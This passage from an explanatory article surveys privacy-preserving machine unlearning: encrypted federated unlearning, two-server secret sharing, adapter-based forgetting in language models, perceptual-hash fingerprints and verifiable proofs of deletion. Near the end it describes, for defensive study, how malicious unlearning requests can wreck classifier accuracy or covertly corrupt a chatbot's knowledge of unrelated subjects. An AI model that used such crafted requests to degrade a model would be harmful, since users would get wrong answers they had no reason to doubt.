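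These are weak tests of secrecy. The largest changes occur early in training, so a much smaller change could still be informative. The study also did not try membership inference or reconstruction on successive versions. A hospital that unlearned one image instead of a tenth of its collection would finish sooner than the others, unless it added unnecessary work to fill the time.

The study used two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ViT-B/32. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 classified 92.4 per cent of test images correctly after one participant unlearned some of its images, compared with 93.8 per cent after full retraining. When the network had to forget a whole category, its accuracy on that category fell to 13 per cent, about the same as after retraining. For individual images, the study reports the network's general accuracy but not how well it forgot them.

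EFU relies on the participants to encrypt and unlearn correctly. It also can't protect a participant if all the others collude with the operator. For example, nine of ten hospitals could subtract their own updates from the total to reveal the tenth's. EFU makes the operator include the deletion in the new model, but it doesn't stop the operator from going back to the old one.

### Splitting the data between two servers

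Another approach splits each number into two random-looking parts. Suppose arithmetic wraps round to zero at 100. To hide the number 7, a client sends a random number, say 62, to one server and 45 to the other, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps round to 7. Neither part reveals anything by itself, but the servers can still calculate with the parts. If they also hold the number 5, split into 90 and 15, one server adds 62 and 90 to get 152, which wraps round to 52, and the other adds 45 and 15 to get 60. Together these make 112, which wraps round to 12, the correct sum.

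Starfish, a system that Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal*, uses this method for federated learning:

1. During training, every client splits its updates between two servers.
2. When a client asks to leave, the servers select the rounds in which its updates pointed most nearly in the same direction as the change in the shared model.
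3. They go back to the initial model and rebuild it from the other clients' updates in those rounds, without putting the parts together.
4. From time to time, the remaining clients help to correct the errors that build up.

Each server can add on its own, but multiplying requires the servers to exchange messages. To reduce the overhead, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is extensive, Starfish skips some rounds and replaces several operations with less demanding approximations. Under certain assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from a retrained one.

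Starfish hides each client's updates, but both servers know who asked to leave, and every version of the shared model is public. The servers also have to keep everyone's updates from every round in case someone asks to leave later.

The protection ends if the two servers combine what they hold. According to *Silent Guardians* (2026), a study of encrypted decision trees, this weakness is inherent in two-server designs, but limiting contact between the servers and deterring collusion can reduce the risk. Two companies in different countries would be safer than two machines under the same administrator. *PDLRecover* (2025) instead spreads the parts among the clients, and a chosen number of them must cooperate to recover anything. If that number is three out of five, two dishonest clients learn nothing, and the data survives the loss of any two parts.

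*FHorgEt* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2026) combines several servers with homomorphic encryption so that the data stays unreadable during training, prediction and unlearning. This means no server ever has a readable copy that it could keep after a deletion. The basic version is secure if all the servers follow the procedure and at least one doesn't share what it knows. The prototype added little to the computing resources needed to train on encrypted data, but those are already large.

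### How far these designs are from a chatbot

The encrypted forest is practical because the clinic prepares the comparisons in advance and the server mostly looks up positions and adjusts small counters. Training a language model, by contrast, involves multiplying and adding billions of numbers for each piece of text.

Research on federated unlearning has reached larger models by giving up most of the secrecy. *FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, October 2026) uses Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Some participants train an adapter to forget their private text, and others train one to preserve useful knowledge. Each participant sends the server its adapter once, along with numbers that measure how strongly its data depends on each parameter. The server merges the adapters and can limit how much it changes the parameters that matter to the participants who want to preserve knowledge.

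When FIRM and an earlier method had each reduced Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 43 per cent, Zephyr scored 48.3 per cent on a general knowledge test with FIRM and 45.9 per cent with the earlier method. Guessing would score 25 per cent on both tests. Across the settings tested, Zephyr's general knowledge score with FIRM fell from 54 to 40 per cent as forgetting became stronger.

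The text stays with the participants, but Shah and colleagues assume a trusted central server, whose operator can see who wants something forgotten and what each adapter contains. The list of numbers that accompanies each adapter could also help an attacker, because for a participant with a single record, each number is the square of an entry in that record's gradient. EFU's encryption would need changes to work with FIRM, because it reveals only the sum of all the updates, and FIRM has to treat participants differently depending on whether they want to forget or preserve.

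| Design | Largest model tested | Content of the forget set | Who asked | That a deletion happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted trees | Forest of 64 small trees | Hidden | The company sees who sends each message, but not which ones are deletions | Hidden |
| EFU | ViT-B/32, an image network | Hidden within a total | Hidden among the participants | Hidden, unless the shared model gives it away |
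| FIRM | Llama-3-8B | Text stays with the participant, but the server receives the adapter | Visible | Visible |

None of these systems would help the patient directly. They assume that the person or organisation asking for deletion took part in training and still holds the data. The patient did not take part, because the provider copied the post from the web, and so has no share of the encryption key.

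### Fingerprints made on the user's own device

StopNCII, a service outside machine unlearning, already uses a simpler way to avoid sending sensitive material. It helps adults whose intimate images someone has shared, or threatened to share, without consent. The person selects an image on their phone, which computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the image and sends only the hash. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of images on their own services and can remove any images that match.

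An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so this purpose requires a *perceptual hash*, which describes an image's overall pattern. A simple one could divide the image into 64 squares and record a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. A smaller copy of the image would give almost the same 64 digits. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) notes that perceptual hashes tolerate some changes in resolution and colour, but that people can alter an image to avoid a match or make a different image that matches.

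The fingerprint can also reveal part of the image. Hawkes (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, used generative AI on consumer hardware to partly reconstruct images from four prominent types of perceptual hash. She recommends treating the hashes almost as carefully as the images and matching them without revealing them.

A provider could use such a fingerprint to search its training data. If it found the image, it could retrain without it or run gradient ascent on its stored copy. The fingerprint alone cannot be used to change the model, because gradient ascent needs the pixels to compute the loss and many different images share the same 64 digits. A provider that has discarded its training data has nothing to match the fingerprint against. If the provider finds a match, its staff can look at the image, so the method protects the person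 mainly from interception and from companies that have no copy.

Text is even harder to handle because hashing each sentence of the post on the patient's phone would let the provider find the three reposts, but not the data broker's summary, which uses different words. Short sentences are also as easy to guess from their hashes as names are, because a thief could test sentences that combine the patient's name with each of a thousand illnesses.

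### Requests that harm other people or the model

Hidden requests are also hard for a provider to check. Before changing a model, the provider needs to know whether the sender is who they claim to be, whether the data is theirs, and whether the request covers only what it should. The identity documents and removal forms described earlier mainly address the first question. Li and colleagues, who developed MAGE, warn that a submitted forget set may include other people's data, which would make the model forget things those people never asked it to forget. They add that a set that looks harmless can be designed to damage the model or make the forgetting reversible.

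*Unlearn and Burn* (2024) showed how much damage malicious requests can do when a provider wrongly assumes that everything in a request came from its training data. Attackers with access to the model's parameters reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10 per cent, and to 0.4 per cent on ImageNet. Attackers without access reduced it to 8.5 and 1.3 per cent. Most of the checks tested either missed carefully disguised requests or blocked too many valid ones. This balance is difficult even with honest users, because a check that required an exact match would reject a person's original photograph if the provider had copied a smaller version from a website.

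Checking that the data was in the training set isn't enough either. Li, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) that a request can appear entirely valid and still damage knowledge about something it doesn't mention. Language models represent different subjects in overlapping ways, so removing one can affect another that seems unrelated. Someone could exploit this to make a chatbot give wrong answers about a company or a medical concept, and an honest user could cause the same harm by accident. A provider that tests only whether the requested subject is gone would miss the damage.

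Their defence leaves the request unchanged and adds a step before unlearning and another after it. The provider first estimates which subjects on a list of protected ones are at risk. After unlearning, it restores knowledge of those that were damaged while keeping the requested subject suppressed. This recovered most of the damaged knowledge in tests on three domains and two model families, but it requires access to the model's internal activity and a good list. A private person whose details overlapped with the patient's would probably not be on the list.

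Kim and colleagues measured damage from trying to unlearn facts that a model had never learned. This gives a provider another reason to check the scope of a request, even when it trusts the sender.

Encryption makes these checks harder. In the encrypted forest, the company can't tell whether a record that a client wants to delete was ever in the training data. Each count runs from 0 to 255 and then wraps round, so if a software fault made the clinic delete the same record twice, a count could go from 0 to 255 and change the leaf's prediction. In EFU, the operator sees only the total, so it could notice that the shared model had become worse but not tell which participant was responsible.

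### Proving that the provider carried out a request

The user may also want to check that the provider has removed a record. Comparing the models cannot settle this, because training with or without a particular record can produce the same parameters. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) therefore ask the provider to prove which calculations it performed, whereas the statistical audits described earlier measure a change in the model's behaviour.

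The proofs rely on a *SNARK*, a short mathematical proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, which others can check without repeating the calculation. The process has four parts:

1. The provider gives each record a unique identifier and proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset.
2. When a user asks for a deletion, the provider runs an agreed unlearning procedure and proves that it did so.
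3. It proves to the user that their record is not in the new dataset.
4. It provides further proofs for later updates, so that it can't quietly put the record back.

Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented this for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, with three unlearning methods. Proving the unlearning added little to the computation needed to prove the training. But a dishonest provider could add the same data again under a new identifier, and they leave that problem open because another person might honestly contribute identical data.

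*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The system can prove the removal of single records, one feature (such as everyone's diagnosis) or a whole category. It also resists known ways of forging a proof. This matters because, as *ZK-APEX* (2025) explains, a provider can exploit the randomness of training to produce a valid-looking proof while the model keeps the information. According to the same paper, proofs of full retraining are impractical because they require too much computation.

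Balbás and colleagues point out that even a genuine proof does not show whether copies of the data or the original model remain. The patient therefore could not rely on one to confirm that the support desk had deleted the six texts.

### What each kind of check reveals

| Approach | What the provider learns | What other people could learn | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the whole forget set | The full text, the applicant's identity and the link between them | Contractors or intruders could read the same material | Harm to knowledge outside the request |
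| A minimal identifier, as in MAGE | A name or short description, then whatever the model says about the person | Anyone who obtained the generated list could read it | Whether the details belong to the applicant or to someone with the same name |
| A proof of unlearning | Nothing new, because the provider already has the record | Whoever checks the proof learns that a deletion took place | Whether the applicant was entitled to it, and whether copies remain |
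| An encrypted request | That a participant sent a message | Possibly something from the changed model | Whose data it was, whether the model ever used it, and what harm the deletion could do |

These approaches can work together. A provider could start with the web addresses of the patient's posts and ask for the text only if it can't find the posts in its archive. One employee could check the passport and pass on only a confirmation, so that the engineers never see the document. A proof could later show the patient that the unlearning had taken place, though it would not replace the identity check.

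Checking for damage needs less personal data than checking identity or ownership. Before releasing the unlearned model, the provider can test it on its own questions about other subjects and return to the original model if the answers are worse. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that general tests may miss harm to one narrow subject, but the provider can add more questions about other subjects without asking the patient for anything else.
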